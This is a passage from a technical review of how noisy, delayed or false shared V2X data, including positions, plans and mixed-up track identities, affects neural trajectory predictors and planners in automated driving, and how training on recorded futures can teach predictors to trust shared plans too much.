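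Without a good satellite signal, a car can estimate its position from its last known location and its motion since. In their simulations of shared positions, Lim, Naito and Lim, in *Trajectory Prediction of Neighboring Vehicles via Periodic Beaconing with Inaccurate GPS Data*, model the error as

error = starting error + 0.08 m/s × time since the last satellite position

With a starting error of 1 m, the estimate would be 2 m out after 12.5 seconds.

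When a vehicle converts points measured relative to itself into map coordinates, a heading error rotates those points around the vehicle. This affects shared sensor data as well as plans, so a 1° error moves a cyclist detected 50 m ahead by 0.9 m. The motion sensor in COOPERSCENE has a specified heading error of 0.5°, which would move the cyclist about half as far. For plans a few seconds long, position error is usually a larger problem than heading error.

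### Plans that run out, forecasts and falsehoods

As a plan ages, it covers less of the time the receiver needs to predict. The example plan covers only 2.5 seconds if it arrives half a second late. Salehi and colleagues use predictors that forecast six seconds ahead, which would leave 3.5 seconds uncovered. The error then depends on what the receiver assumes about those 3.5 seconds. If it assumes constant speed and the car brakes at 1 m/s² throughout, the forecast is wrong by 6 m at the end. The controller in the study by Gupta and colleagues instead assumes that the sender stops where its plan ends. That is cautious for a car following the sender, but if the example car kept going, the forecast would end 52 m short of its true position. The plans in that study lasted 16 seconds, so the gap would rarely arise.

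Some shared plans are partly or wholly forecasts. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe a loop in which each vehicle predicts the surrounding traffic, uses that prediction to make a plan and broadcasts the plan, which other vehicles use in their own predictions. They expect this to improve everyone's forecasts. The loop could also spread mistakes. A car that wrongly expects the vehicle ahead to keep moving will broadcast a plan based on that error. If a third car bases its plan on that message, its plan will agree with the first but won't be independent evidence for it.

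The whole message from a human-driven car may be a forecast of what its driver will do. Without cooperative inputs, the Ulm network's top-1 forecast was off by about 3.1 m after three seconds. A car that predicted its own driver this well and broadcast the result as a plan would have an average error above the 2 m threshold, though data from its navigation system and pedals should reduce the error.

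Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a format that better conveys uncertainty, in which the sender gives upper and lower limits for its speed and acceleration. For a human driver, these limits are based on past driving in similar situations. In one example, the speed is between 22 and 25 m/s over five seconds, which leaves the final position uncertain by up to 15 m. The format needed only 51 bytes, but the Ulm network has no input for such limits.

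An attacker who shares false data can choose the size of the error. One who wants to avoid notice would presumably stay within the range of ordinary errors. A plan that is 5% too fast puts the example car 2.3 m too far ahead after three seconds, and could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

### Random error and constant bias

Random error varies from one time step to the next, so a receiver can reduce it by combining several measurements. The average of *n* independent errors with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With σ = 1 m and twenty positions, that is 0.22 m. For a moving car, the receiver has to fit a track through the positions, which leaves about 0.4 m at the latest one if the speed is constant. A bias *b* is the same in every measurement and does not shrink. With both present, the typical error of the average is

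√(*b*² + σ²/*n*)

so a 1 m bias leaves at least 1 m of error, however many messages arrive.

Random error affects speed estimates more than a constant offset does. The Ulm network takes the difference between successive positions, so a constant offset cancels out. But if each position has an independent random error of 1 m, the difference has an error of about 1.4 m. Over a time step of 0.1 seconds, this is a speed error of about 14 m/s, nearly the example car's actual speed.

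Satellite positioning errors can fall between these two cases. An error that drifts slowly behaves much like a bias over the few seconds of past movement that a predictor uses. A test that draws a new random error at every time step does not reproduce this drift. Errors in plans are often systematic too. A wrong starting position shifts all the points in a plan together, so averaging over the points does not reduce the error.

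The receiver can find a bias only by checking the shared data against an independent reference, such as its own sensors' view of the same road users. Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues (2026), in *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, do this with shared sensor data at a public junction in Braunschweig, Germany. Their system compares the road users that both the sender and the receiver detect, and searches for the position shift and clock offset that make the two sets of detections match best.

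The method estimates clock error and position error together because they are easy to confuse. For a single car at a steady 15 m/s, a clock error of 0.1 seconds looks the same as a position error of 1.5 m along the road. The two can be told apart only when the car changes speed or when the scene includes vehicles moving at other speeds or in other directions. If the receiver can see neither the sender nor any road user that both have detected, it has nothing to compare the shared data with, and it depends most on shared data for the vehicles it cannot see.

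## What wrong inputs do to the forecast

The best measurements of how wrong shared data affects a neural predictor come from Salehi and colleagues. They added random errors to the past positions of road users, as if other vehicles had reported them by V2X, and measured how much worse five predictors performed. Their test included no intended paths or planned trajectories, and it assumed that every message arrived without delay. The evidence on false plans comes from simulated planners and from the design of the Ulm network.

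### Five predictors with noisy positions

The five predictors are DeMo, DeMo++, QCNet, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE. All are transformers that produce six candidate trajectories, each with a probability. The researchers used published versions trained on Argoverse 2, a collection of about 250,000 traffic scenes from six American cities. Each scene gives five seconds of past movement at ten positions a second, and the predictor forecasts the next six seconds. The tracks are cleaner than any a car could collect while driving, because the dataset's makers combined and smoothed the recordings afterward. The dataset also includes road users up to 250 m away, beyond the range of the ego vehicle's sensors.

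Salehi and colleagues therefore had to decide which positions the ego vehicle could have measured itself. In their model, its sensors never detect a target behind another road user. Otherwise, the chance of detection depends on the distance *d* in metres:

- up to 90 m, detection is certain
- between 90 m and 140 m, the chance is (140 − *d*) / 50
- from 140 m, it is zero

At 115 m, for example, the ego vehicle has a 50% chance of detecting a target in plain view. When it detects the target, the researchers add small errors to the target's position, speed and heading, each with a standard deviation of 0.001 × *d* (in metres, metres per second and radians, respectively). When it misses the target, it receives the position by V2X, and the researchers add a position error with a standard deviation of up to 2 m.

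The table shows the results for DeMo++, which the researchers examined most closely. All rows except the first include the sensing noise.

| V2X noise (standard deviation) | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | Top-1 average error (m) | Top-1 final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.61 | 1.12 | 12% | 1.50 | 3.70 |
| 0 m (sensing noise only) | 0.86 | 1.39 | 16% | 1.77 | 4.20 |
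| 0.1 m | 0.95 | 1.48 | 17% | 1.91 | 4.43 |
| 0.5 m | 1.33 | 1.88 | 23% | 2.64 | 5.50 |
| 1.0 m | 1.82 | 2.52 | 28% | 3.54 | 6.90 |
| 1.5 m | 2.18 | 3.00 | 31% | 4.25 | 8.10 |
| 2.0 m | 2.46 | 3.40 | 33% | 4.79 | 9.03 |

Compared with clean data, 2 m of noise quadruples minADE and more than triples the average error of the top-1 forecast. Even 0.5 m of noise, well below the metre-level errors that satellite positioning can produce in cities, more than doubles minADE.

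Sensing noise alone raised the minADE of DeMo++ by 41%, although the researchers describe the predictors as largely robust to it. That increase is surprisingly large for position errors of a few centimetres, so heading errors may be the main reason. At 50 m, the noise model gives heading errors a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, or nearly 3°. An error of that size would move a point 50 m further along the forecast sideways by about 2.5 m. The researchers did not test position and heading errors separately.

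They also conclude that noise damages the shape of a forecast more than its end point, because minADE rose by a larger factor than minFDE. The figures do not clearly support this, since minFDE rose more in metres, by 2.28 m compared with 1.85 m for minADE. A forecast that had the right shape but started in the wrong place would also raise minADE by a larger factor, because it would add about the same distance to both measures and minADE starts from a smaller value.

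The other four predictors also became much less accurate, and across all five the error grew by a factor of up to about six. Forecast-MAE had the largest minADE and minFDE. With 2 m noise, SIMPL's minFDE reached 5 m, while DeMo++ and QCNet stayed below 4 m. DeMo++ was the most robust overall because its miss rate was much lower than QCNet's.

A predictor's accuracy on clean data only roughly indicates its robustness. Of the predictors compared, the two most sensitive, SIMPL and Forecast-MAE, also ranked lowest on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, at 134th and 80th. But Forecast-MAE was more sensitive than SIMPL despite ranking higher, and DeMo++ was the most robust despite ranking two places below DeMo.

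The predictors also went wrong in different ways. In the example scenes with 2 m noise, the candidates from QCNet and SIMPL scattered widely, and some left the road. Those from DeMo, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE mostly stayed together and pointed roughly the right way, though some of DeMo++'s also crossed the road's edge. Scattered candidates would probably make a planner unnecessarily cautious. Candidates that agree but are wrong could be more dangerous, since the planner would have little sign of the error.

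### Targets that the ego vehicle cannot see

The averages in the table combine targets in plain view with targets known only from V2X. To separate them, Salehi and colleagues grouped targets by visibility, the share of the five-second history in which the ego vehicle's own sensors detected the target. With 2 m V2X noise, errors rose sharply for targets with less than 10% visibility.

Even for targets with more than 90% visibility, minFDE was 37% higher than with clean data, minADE 52% higher and the miss rate 58% higher. The researchers conclude that a small proportion of noisy V2X positions is enough to make predictions substantially worse. They may be right, but sensing noise probably explains much of the increase, since it raised the same measures by 24%, 41% and 33% across all targets without any V2X noise. Errors in the positions of neighbouring vehicles may also have contributed.

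*Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi et al., June 2026) had already reported a similar test on DeMo++ alone. The test assumed better sensors, which always detected an unobstructed target within 110 m and sometimes detected one up to 200 m away. With 2 m V2X noise, these sensors reduced minADE only from 2.46 m to 2.37 m and the top-1 average error only from 4.79 m to 4.63 m. Most of the noisy positions therefore probably belonged to targets hidden behind other road users, which longer-range sensors still cannot detect.

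With V2X noise of only 0.1 m, the longer sensing range slightly increased the top-1 final error, from 4.43 m to 4.48 m. This is probably because sensing noise reaches 0.2 m at 200 m, so the positions received by V2X were more accurate than the ego vehicle's own measurements. A receiver that always prefers its own sensors could therefore lose accuracy when the sender has very good positioning.

In one example in the June paper, a target moves out of range after the ego vehicle has detected it for 1.5 seconds, so the ego vehicle relies on V2X for the last 3.5 seconds before the forecast. These latest positions matter most because they show the target's current speed and direction. With noise of 0.1 or 0.2 m, the forecasts stayed close to those from clean data, but with 2 m noise some left the road.

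### Jitter and constant offset

The meaning of these results depends on whether the V2X error changes from one position to the next or stays the same along the track. Salehi and colleagues state that they drew new sensing noise at each time step, but neither paper says this about the V2X noise.

The results suggest that the errors varied along each track rather than staying constant. A Kalman filter, which smooths a track but cannot remove a constant offset, reduced the errors. After retraining on noisy data, DeMo++ also kept its minFDE at about 1.5 m with V2X noise of 5 m. A constant error of that size would displace a track by more than 6 m on average, and a predictor would have little information to correct it.

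If the error changes at each step, the target appears to jump. With 2 m noise, its apparent speed is typically wrong by about 28 m/s. A predictor trained only on smooth tracks presumably treats some of these jumps as real movement, which would explain why its candidate trajectories scatter or leave the road.

With a constant position offset, the forecast would probably have the right shape but start in the wrong place. But if the offset put the target vehicle in the next lane, the network might wrongly predict that the vehicle would take an exit.

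Real satellite errors often resemble an offset more than jitter, so the fourfold increase in minADE may overstate how much they would distort the shape of a forecast. But the tests do not cover the risk of a target in the wrong lane, so the harm could be greater than they show.

The closest test of a common offset comes from object detection, where a network finds road users' present positions. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* gives a camera-based detector the positions of nearby road users as additional input. It tests the detector with a separate error for each road user, as if every sender had misjudged its own position, and with a single shift for all of them, as if the ego vehicle had misjudged its position.

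With exact shared positions, the detector scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for cameras alone. With a position error of 2 m, it scored only about 0.10, far worse than with no shared data, whether the errors were separate or common. This happened because the detector had learned to rely on exact positions.

Salehi and colleagues did not make the equivalent comparison for predictors. An engineer would want to know whether a predictor forecasts a car in plain view better without that car's noisy V2X positions. If the car is hidden, the predictor cannot forecast its path at all without them.

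### Mixed-up identities

Shared tracks can contain identity errors as well as position errors. Tracking software sometimes gives one road user two identities or joins the tracks of two road users into one. When a receiver combines such tracks with its own, the predictor gets a history that no single road user followed.

*V2X-RECT* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on V2X-Seq, the dataset used to test Co-MTP. The system compares the tracks from both sources at each moment and splits or merges those that do not correspond. Removing this correction raised minADE from 0.53 m to 0.58 m and minFDE from 0.80 m to 0.83 m.

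These differences are small, but they are averages over a dataset in which most tracks were presumably correct. The error could be much larger for a road user whose track had just switched to someone else's. A similar fault could affect shared plans. If two cars are driving side by side and a receiver matches one car's planned turn to the other, it will predict that the wrong car will turn, even though the plan itself is accurate.

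### How each failure shows

The table lists the main ways wrong inputs can harm a forecast and the strength of the evidence for each. "Design only" marks failures that follow from how the Ulm network uses paths and plans but that Strohbeck and colleagues did not test.

| Failure | What an assessor would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts leave the road | Candidates scatter or cross the road's edge | Example scenes with noisy shared positions, but no count of how often |
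| The best candidate no longer ranks first | Top-1 error rises, possibly without a rise in minADE | Measured top-1 error with noisy shared positions, but ranking only in examples |
| Tracks of different road users mix | A target's history jumps or breaks off | Measured with shared tracks |
| A false path suppresses the true manoeuvre | All candidates follow the path | Design only |
| A neighbour's false plan changes the target's forecast speed | The target appears to clear a gap too early or too late | Design only |
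| A false trajectory reaches the planner unexamined | One trajectory with no alternatives, and no change in the accuracy figures | Design only, though a simulation of another planner shows possible consequences |

The evidence that noise makes DeMo++ worse at ranking its six forecasts is weaker than it first appears. In one example, the top-1 forecast was no longer the most accurate under high noise, and in the June paper Salehi and colleagues found that it was often the least accurate. But the top-1 forecast is usually not the best even with clean data. Its final error was 3.3 times that of the best candidate with clean data and 2.7 times with 2 m noise, so the relative gap narrowed.

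In metres, however, the gap grew from 2.6 m to 5.6 m, and a planner that relies on the top-1 forecast is affected by the full error. The share of cases in which the most probable candidate is also the closest would measure ranking directly. Random choice among six candidates would give about 17%.

#### A false path

A correct path helps the forecast by ruling out other manoeuvres, so a wrong path could rule out the true one.

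Suppose a car's navigation computer broadcasts a path straight across a junction, but the driver turns right and is 9 m along the side road when the forecast ends. Without the broadcast path, one of the six candidate trajectories might have covered the turn. If all six follow the path, the closest any of them can end to the car is 9 m, at the junction itself. A candidate at the correct speed would end 9 m past the junction, 12.7 m from the car.

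An assessor would notice this failure in minFDE, because no good candidate is left. If the network instead kept one candidate for the turn but gave it a very low probability, the error would be harder to notice. Strohbeck and colleagues tested paths that were too short or too long, but not paths along the wrong road, so it is unclear which would happen.

#### A neighbour's false plan

When the network is given the future speed of the car ahead, its forecast for the target is often less conservative, as Strohbeck and colleagues found with accurate plans. If that speed is wrong, this forecast is more dangerous than the one the network would make without it.

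Suppose a car broadcasts a plan to continue at 15 m/s but then brakes at 3 m/s², and the car behind it starts to brake equally hard one second later. Three seconds after the first car starts braking, the second car is 6 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the network forecasts constant speed for the second car because of the false plan, the ego vehicle may expect a gap behind that car that has not yet opened.

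A false plan would probably have a modest effect on average, since accurate trajectories from all the neighbours reduced minFDE by only 5%. But the average includes many targets with no vehicle close ahead, and the effect on a car directly behind the sender could be much larger. One false plan can also distort several forecasts, and the planner would then receive forecasts that are consistent because they share the same error.

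### False plans in the planner

The Ulm design passes broadcast trajectories straight to the planner and excludes the vehicles that sent them from its accuracy figures. An assessor can therefore find errors in those trajectories only by looking at how the ego vehicle drives.

A simulation in *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the possible consequences of wrong inputs. Each vehicle broadcasts a cost function, a formula for what it is trying to achieve, instead of a trajectory. The receiver uses this formula, without a neural predictor, to calculate how both vehicles will move.

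In the main experiment, one car tries to merge in front of a second car that has sent a message offering to make way. In half of the runs, the offer is false and the second car keeps its speed. The researchers compared a planner that always treated the message as true, one that ignored it and chose between two other possible intentions, and one that compared all three intentions with the second car's observed movement. They counted a merge as risky if the closest distance between two vehicles came within 30% of the collision threshold. They ran each combination 100 times.

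| Planner | Risky merges, false message | Risky merges, true message | Collisions, true message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the message | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores the message | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Checks the message | 1% | 0% | 0% |

No run with a false message ended in a collision. The planner that treated the message as true recalculated its trajectory regularly, but it used the same false intention each time, so it kept predicting that the other car would yield even while that car was not slowing down.

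On these figures, a planner that treated every message as true would have fewer risky merges than one that ignored them all, if fewer than about 22% of messages were false. This threshold is very rough because it is based on a handful of risky merges in one simulated scenario. It also does not account for collisions, which happened only when the planner ignored a true message.

Chahine and colleagues also simulated a junction where a car turning left falsely communicated that it would slow down for others. A second car relied on this message and drove in front of the turning car, and the two collided. When the other cars checked the message against the turning car's movement, the second car detected that the turning car was not braking and accelerated out of the way. This single constructed example shows that a false message about a car's intention can cause a collision, but not how often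 that happens.

An accurate plan that arrives late may do much less harm. Gupta and colleagues had a real car follow a simulated one and delayed the messages between the cars by up to two seconds. When the messages contained only the leading car's current state, the following car's controller assumed that the last reported acceleration would continue. Seven trials with two vehicles ended in a simulated collision, as did seven with three vehicles.

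When the messages contained the leading car's plan, there were no collisions, even when the controller did not correct for the delay. The error in matching the leading car's speed grew by at most 5%, compared with up to 93% without the plan. The researchers say that sharing plans replaces the need for recent messages with a need for accurate ones, but they did not test inaccurate plans, which they list among the remaining collision risks.

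Deliberately false plans could be worse than any of these cases, because an attacker can choose the moment and the victim. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) identifies 16 attacks on the service that SAE defines in J3186 and rates eight of them as high-risk. Every message in the service carries a digital signature, which proves that the sender belongs to the network but not that the content is true.

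In one attack, the sender asks two cars in separate messages to complete manoeuvres at the same place and time. Each request looks harmless on its own, but together they direct the cars towards each other. In another, the attacker uses several identities to negotiate manoeuvres between vehicles that do not exist, and a receiver that trusted the messages would plan around those vehicles. The researchers rated the risks by their own judgement and did not run the attacks against a predictor or a planner.

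## Why training on recorded futures can teach too much trust

A neural predictor learns from examples how much to rely on a shared plan. Ideally, each example would contain the plan a vehicle broadcast and a record of what that vehicle and the surrounding traffic then did. No large public dataset appears to contain both, so researchers give the network each vehicle's recorded future in place of its plan. This can teach the network to rely too heavily on plans, because the vehicle always follows the stand-in plan, and that plan already includes the driver's reactions to surrounding traffic.

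### What the public datasets contain

The data shortage that Strohbeck and colleagues described in 2023 persists. A search in late 2026 found datasets of real messages, of shared sensor data and of automated driving, but no sizeable dataset that includes broadcast plans.

Of the datasets already described, *CAMASA* contains vehicles' present states and hazard warnings, and Wu and colleagues' recordings contain sensor data and radio measurements. *V2AIX* (2024), an earlier and much smaller collection of messages from public roads, dates from when the message for coordinating manoeuvres was still being standardised. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) groups the main V2X datasets by use, such as detection, tracking or forecasting, and does not describe any of them as containing broadcast plans.

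Recordings of automated vehicles could in principle fill the gap if they included the vehicles' plans, since such vehicles always have one. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents over 100 hours of driving by production vehicles in autonomous mode. For each key moment, it provides the vehicle's trajectory over the past six seconds and the next five, but this is again the trajectory that the vehicle drove. The paper treats the driving software as a black box and does not mention recording its plans.

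One small exception may be the US Federal Highway Administration's *Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024), a public set of logs from tests in Florida in which automated vehicles drove in platoons and cooperated at merges. The vehicles ran the agency's CARMA software, and the *Carma-platform v4.2.0* documentation describes a component that turns a vehicle's planned trajectory into a message for broadcast. It is unclear from the catalogue entry whether the logs include these messages. If they do, there are probably too few to train a network, but they could provide a first measurement of how far vehicles depart from the plans they send.

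### Two problems with a recorded future

Suppose a recorded scene contains five road users. In training, Strohbeck and colleagues might have the network forecast the first and third, and give it the recorded futures of the other three as if those vehicles had broadcast them as plans. They warn that a network trained on exact recordings would rely heavily on the accuracy of the plans it receives. To prevent this, they randomly speed up or slow down each recording. The next section examines this method.

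Changing the speed does not solve the second problem. Imagine 100 recorded encounters between cars A and B at a narrow merge. In 80 of them, B kept going and A waited. In the other 20, B slowed down and A went first. A network that receives A's recorded future learns that B yields whenever A goes first, because B did so in all 20 of those cases. But A may have gone first only because B had slowed down. The recordings do not show what B would have done in the other 80 cases if A had pulled out anyway. Playing A's trajectory back 10% slower does not change this pattern.

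A real plan would contain less information than a recorded future. When A makes its plan, it can only predict whether B will slow down, whereas A's recorded future reflects what B actually did.

### Observing a future and imposing it

Researchers first examined this problem for plans that the ego vehicle was considering. For example, a planner may need to predict how another driver would respond if the ego vehicle pulled out now. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict such responses using 19 million recorded scenarios. In 95% of the training samples, the network received the true future of one randomly chosen vehicle and had to forecast the vehicles around it. This reduced its average error, weighted by the probability of each candidate forecast, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m.

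Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that a network trained this way answers a different question from the one the planner asks. They distinguish two probabilities:

- *p*(human's future | starting states, robot car's future)
- *p*(human's future | starting states, do(robot car's future))

The first, the conditional forecast, describes what human drivers did in cases where the other car happened to drive this trajectory. The second, the interventional forecast, describes what human drivers would do if someone made the other car drive this trajectory regardless of how they behaved. The "do" is notation from the statistical theory of causation and marks an action imposed from outside.

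In ordinary traffic, the human driver and the robot car influence each other. Imposing a trajectory on the robot car removes the human's influence on it, but the robot car still influences the human. A planner about to commit to a trajectory needs the interventional forecast, which treats that trajectory as imposed. The conditional forecast in effect predicts what a human would do if they knew the robot car's plan in advance.

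### Two cars and a crossing point

Tang and colleagues show the difference in a simulation. A human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is moving at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The robot car plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

The simulated human follows the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers accelerate and brake, with some random variation. Every 0.2 seconds, the simulation gives the right of way to the car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed, and the other car aims to stop at the crossing point. At the start, the human would reach the crossing in 1.9 seconds and the robot car in 3 seconds, so the human has the right of way.

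If there were no random variation and the human kept to 8 m/s, the right of way would pass to the robot car after 0.75 seconds, when the human would be only 9 m from the crossing. If the human still did not brake, the robot car would reach the crossing 1 second later, when the human would be 1 m from the crossing.

For the conditional forecast, the researchers assumed that a human drove the robot car too. They weighted each simulated run by how likely that driver would have been to follow the robot car's plan in that run. If the other car keeps coming, a driver without the right of way would probably slow down instead of following the plan, so such runs get little weight. Runs in which the other driver happens to slow down early get more. For the interventional forecast, the researchers made the robot car carry out its plan and simulated how the other driver reacted.

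In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and even when yielding, braked much later than forecast. A planner relying on the conditional forecast would have judged the manoeuvre safe.

Tang and colleagues show the results of 10,000 runs as histograms and do not give a collision rate. They also chose an aggressive plan that few drivers would follow in the robot car's position. The two forecasts should differ less for a plan that a human driver might well have followed.

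### Does the end of a plan change the start of the forecast?

Recordings contain no imposed trajectories, so they cannot show directly whether a network has this bias. But a driver who does not know a plan cannot react to its later parts before they happen, so Tang and colleagues test whether later parts of a plan influence earlier parts of the forecast.

They applied the test to Trajectron++, a predictor that can take the ego vehicle's future as an input, using nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. They divided the ego vehicle's six-second plan into three two-second segments and measured how much each segment improved the forecast for the first two seconds. They removed a segment by replacing it with samples from a version of Trajectron++ that forecast the ego vehicle's movement without seeing its plan.

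The benefit of a segment can depend on which others the network already has, so the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With three segments, the value of the third is

⅓ × (gain when added to neither of the others) + ⅙ × (gain when added to the first) + ⅙ × (gain when added to the second) + ⅓ × (gain when added to both)

The three values add up to the total benefit of the plan. If the network treats the plan as imposed, only the first segment should have a value clearly above zero.

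Trajectron++ receives the plan in two ways. One feeds it in step by step as the forecast advances, which preserves the order of events. The other summarises the whole plan at the start, so the plan's last seconds can affect the first seconds of the forecast. The table shows how much each segment reduced the average error at the two-second mark, with and without the summary.

| Segment of the plan | Original network | Summary blocked |
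|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 3.3 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 2–4 s | 1.2 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 4–6 s | 1.1 cm | 0.0 cm |

In the original network, about 40% of the benefit came from parts of the plan that lay further in the future than the forecast. The average benefits were tiny, but they included many scenes in which the vehicles hardly affected each other. The standard deviations were five to seven times as large, so the effect must have been much stronger in some scenes. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether this effect would have led a planner into danger.

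The usual accuracy figures would not have shown the fault. The last column of the next table measures how improbable the true trajectory was under the network's prediction, so lower is better.

| Input to Trajectron++ | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| Plan, original network | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| Plan, summary blocked | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

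Blocking the summary did not worsen minADE or minFDE, but the faulty network looks clearly better when measured by likelihood. Tang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable with recorded data, because the recorded drivers did adapt to each other and a network that uses this will score higher. They propose that benchmarks admit only networks whose later segments have values below a small threshold. This would be a minimum requirement, because a network can follow the order of events and still be wrong about a plan unlike any in its training data. They therefore recommend a separate check that detects unfamiliar plans.

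### Later work on the problem

Researchers at Waymo, a developer of automated vehicles, later measured the same effect in *MotionLM*, a network that forecasts in half-second steps (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023). At each step, the network chooses a movement for every vehicle based only on what all of them have done so far. To test a plan, the researchers fixed one vehicle's movements and let the network choose the others'. They compared this with a version that could see the fixed vehicle's whole future from the start.

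Giving the network the plan step by step reduced minFDE by 1.7% compared with giving it no plan, and giving it the whole plan at once reduced minFDE by 3.5%. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from information that the other drivers could not have had. Seff and colleagues note that the additional accuracy came largely from forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. For example, an automated vehicle waiting behind another car may evaluate a plan to drive forward into the space that car occupies. In recordings, a car moves forward like this when the one in front has pulled away, so a network given the whole plan may forecast that the car in front will move, when in reality the automated vehicle would hit it.

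Working step by step does not remove every false connection. Two drivers may both set off because of something missing from the data, such as a police officer's gesture, and the network may then learn to treat one driver's move as the cause of the other's. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about predictive models in general, that taking an action as input does not by itself show how others would respond to an action nobody took.

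The step-by-step method has since become easier to adopt. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) applied it to an existing predictor, SMART, without retraining or changing it. After each step, they replace the movement SMART generated for the ego vehicle with the planned one. They call this exact conditioning, but in the terms of Tang and colleagues it is an intervention, because nothing in the procedure favours futures in which other road users make the plan easier to carry out.

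Other researchers still train on the conditional forecast. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained this way. It needs only a rough version of the ego vehicle's future, so it depends less on the plan being exact. But even a rough left turn taken from a recording shows that the driver found a gap.

### When the other driver has received the plan

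All of this work concerns a plan that one vehicle is given in a recording or considers for itself, such as the imitated ego plan in Co-MTP. We found no study that tested how far the argument applies to plans received from other vehicles, so this can only be inferred.

One difference is that the ego vehicle does not choose the plans it receives. The sender chose its plan after observing the traffic, so the ego vehicle is right to treat the message as an observation and learn from it, but not as proof of what will happen. Suppose the sender plans to go first because its own predictor expects a human driver to yield. The plan then shows what the sender expects, and the human may not yield. A network trained on recorded futures would treat the same plan as strong evidence that the human will yield.

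The other difference is that a target may also have received the plan and taken it into account when making its own, as in the loop that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe. Such a target does know the plan in advance, so the assumption that Tang and colleagues criticise is correct for it.

In the crossing example, if the car approaching at 8 m/s received the robot car's plan at the start, it could stop within the 15 m by braking at 2.1 m/s². A driver without the plan who noticed the danger only when the right of way changed, 9 m from the crossing, would have to brake at 3.6 m/s² even with an instant reaction. Seff and colleagues cite research showing that drivers usually need at least half a second to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. After that delay, only 5 m would remain, and the driver would have to brake at 6.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

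Drivers without a radio anticipate others to some extent, and *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) gives this as the reason for supplying its predictor with the ego vehicle's whole plan. But these drivers have to guess from what they can see, such as an indicator or a car edging forward. An exact plan for the next several seconds gives the network far more information than these drivers have.

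The Ulm network cannot make this distinction. It has no input for whether a target has received a plan, and none of the drivers in its training data had received one. A path sent by the target would show that the target has a radio, but a human driver may never see what the radio receives. Much like Trajectron++, the network combines all future positions in a neighbour's plan before it forecasts, so it would probably fail the Shapley test. If about half of the benefit from neighbours' plans came from this, as in the Waymo experiment, the 5% reduction in minFDE that Strohbeck and colleagues measured would shrink to 2 or 3%.

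An engineer could instead use a step-by-step predictor for most targets and input the ego vehicle's whole plan only for automated vehicles that have confirmed receiving it. The Shapley test would then apply only to the other targets, since a vehicle that has received the plan may correctly react early to its later parts. If it is unclear whether a target has the plan, the ego vehicle should assume that it doesn't. If that assumption is wrong, the target will brake earlier than forecast and the ego vehicle will have been too cautious. If the ego vehicle instead wrongly assumes that the target has the plan, it could move in expecting a gap that never opens.

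## Training for missing and inaccurate data

Developers can keep a network from relying too heavily on shared plans by adding errors to the recorded future trajectories that serve as plans during training. Altering training data in this way is called augmentation. For the Ulm network, Strohbeck and colleagues used the most complete published augmentation scheme for shared paths and planned trajectories.

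### The Ulm procedure

For each training scene, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random share between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. This share of the road users will count as cooperative.
2. Draw a second random share, θ, to split the *N* cooperative road users. Of these, ⌊*N*θ + ½⌋ send planned trajectories and the rest send only paths.
3. Speed up or slow down each cooperative road user's recorded future by a random speed factor β between 0 and 2.
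4. For the path senders, place a point every 2 m along the altered future and discard the times.
5. Let the network forecast everyone except the trajectory senders, and compare each forecast with the unaltered recording.

Suppose a scene has ten road users, the first share is 0.5 and the second is 0.3. Five of the road users are cooperative. Two of these send trajectories and three send paths. The network forecasts the eight road users that do not send trajectories, three with a path and five without.

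If the second share is also uniform, about a quarter of road users send trajectories, a quarter send paths and half send nothing. Scenes in which nobody sends anything are rare in training, because with ten road users and ordinary rounding, the first share would have to fall below 0.05. Such scenes are normal on real roads in 2026, so an engineer might set the first share to zero in, say, a third of the training scenes. Strohbeck and colleagues did not compare different distributions.

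### Altering a 30 m future

Suppose a car drives straight on at 10 m/s, so that its recorded future covers 30 m in three seconds. The altered position at time *t* is the recorded position at time β*t*:

| Time | Recorded (m) | β = 0.5 (m) | β = 1.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 s | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 s | 30 | 15 | 45 |

At β = 0.5, the altered future uses only the first 1.5 seconds of the recording, and the path is 15 m long. At β = 1.5, the recording runs out after two seconds, and the last 15 m continue in a straight line.

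If the car began to turn after 20 m, the shortened 15 m path would end before the turn. The extended 45 m path would include the start of the turn but then continue straight in the last recorded direction, perhaps across the pavement.

The range of β is very wide. If all values are equally likely, the altered trajectory in this example is off by 15 m on average after three seconds, and only about 7% of draws keep it within 2 m of the true trajectory. A network trained on such inaccurate plans might rely too little on accurate ones.

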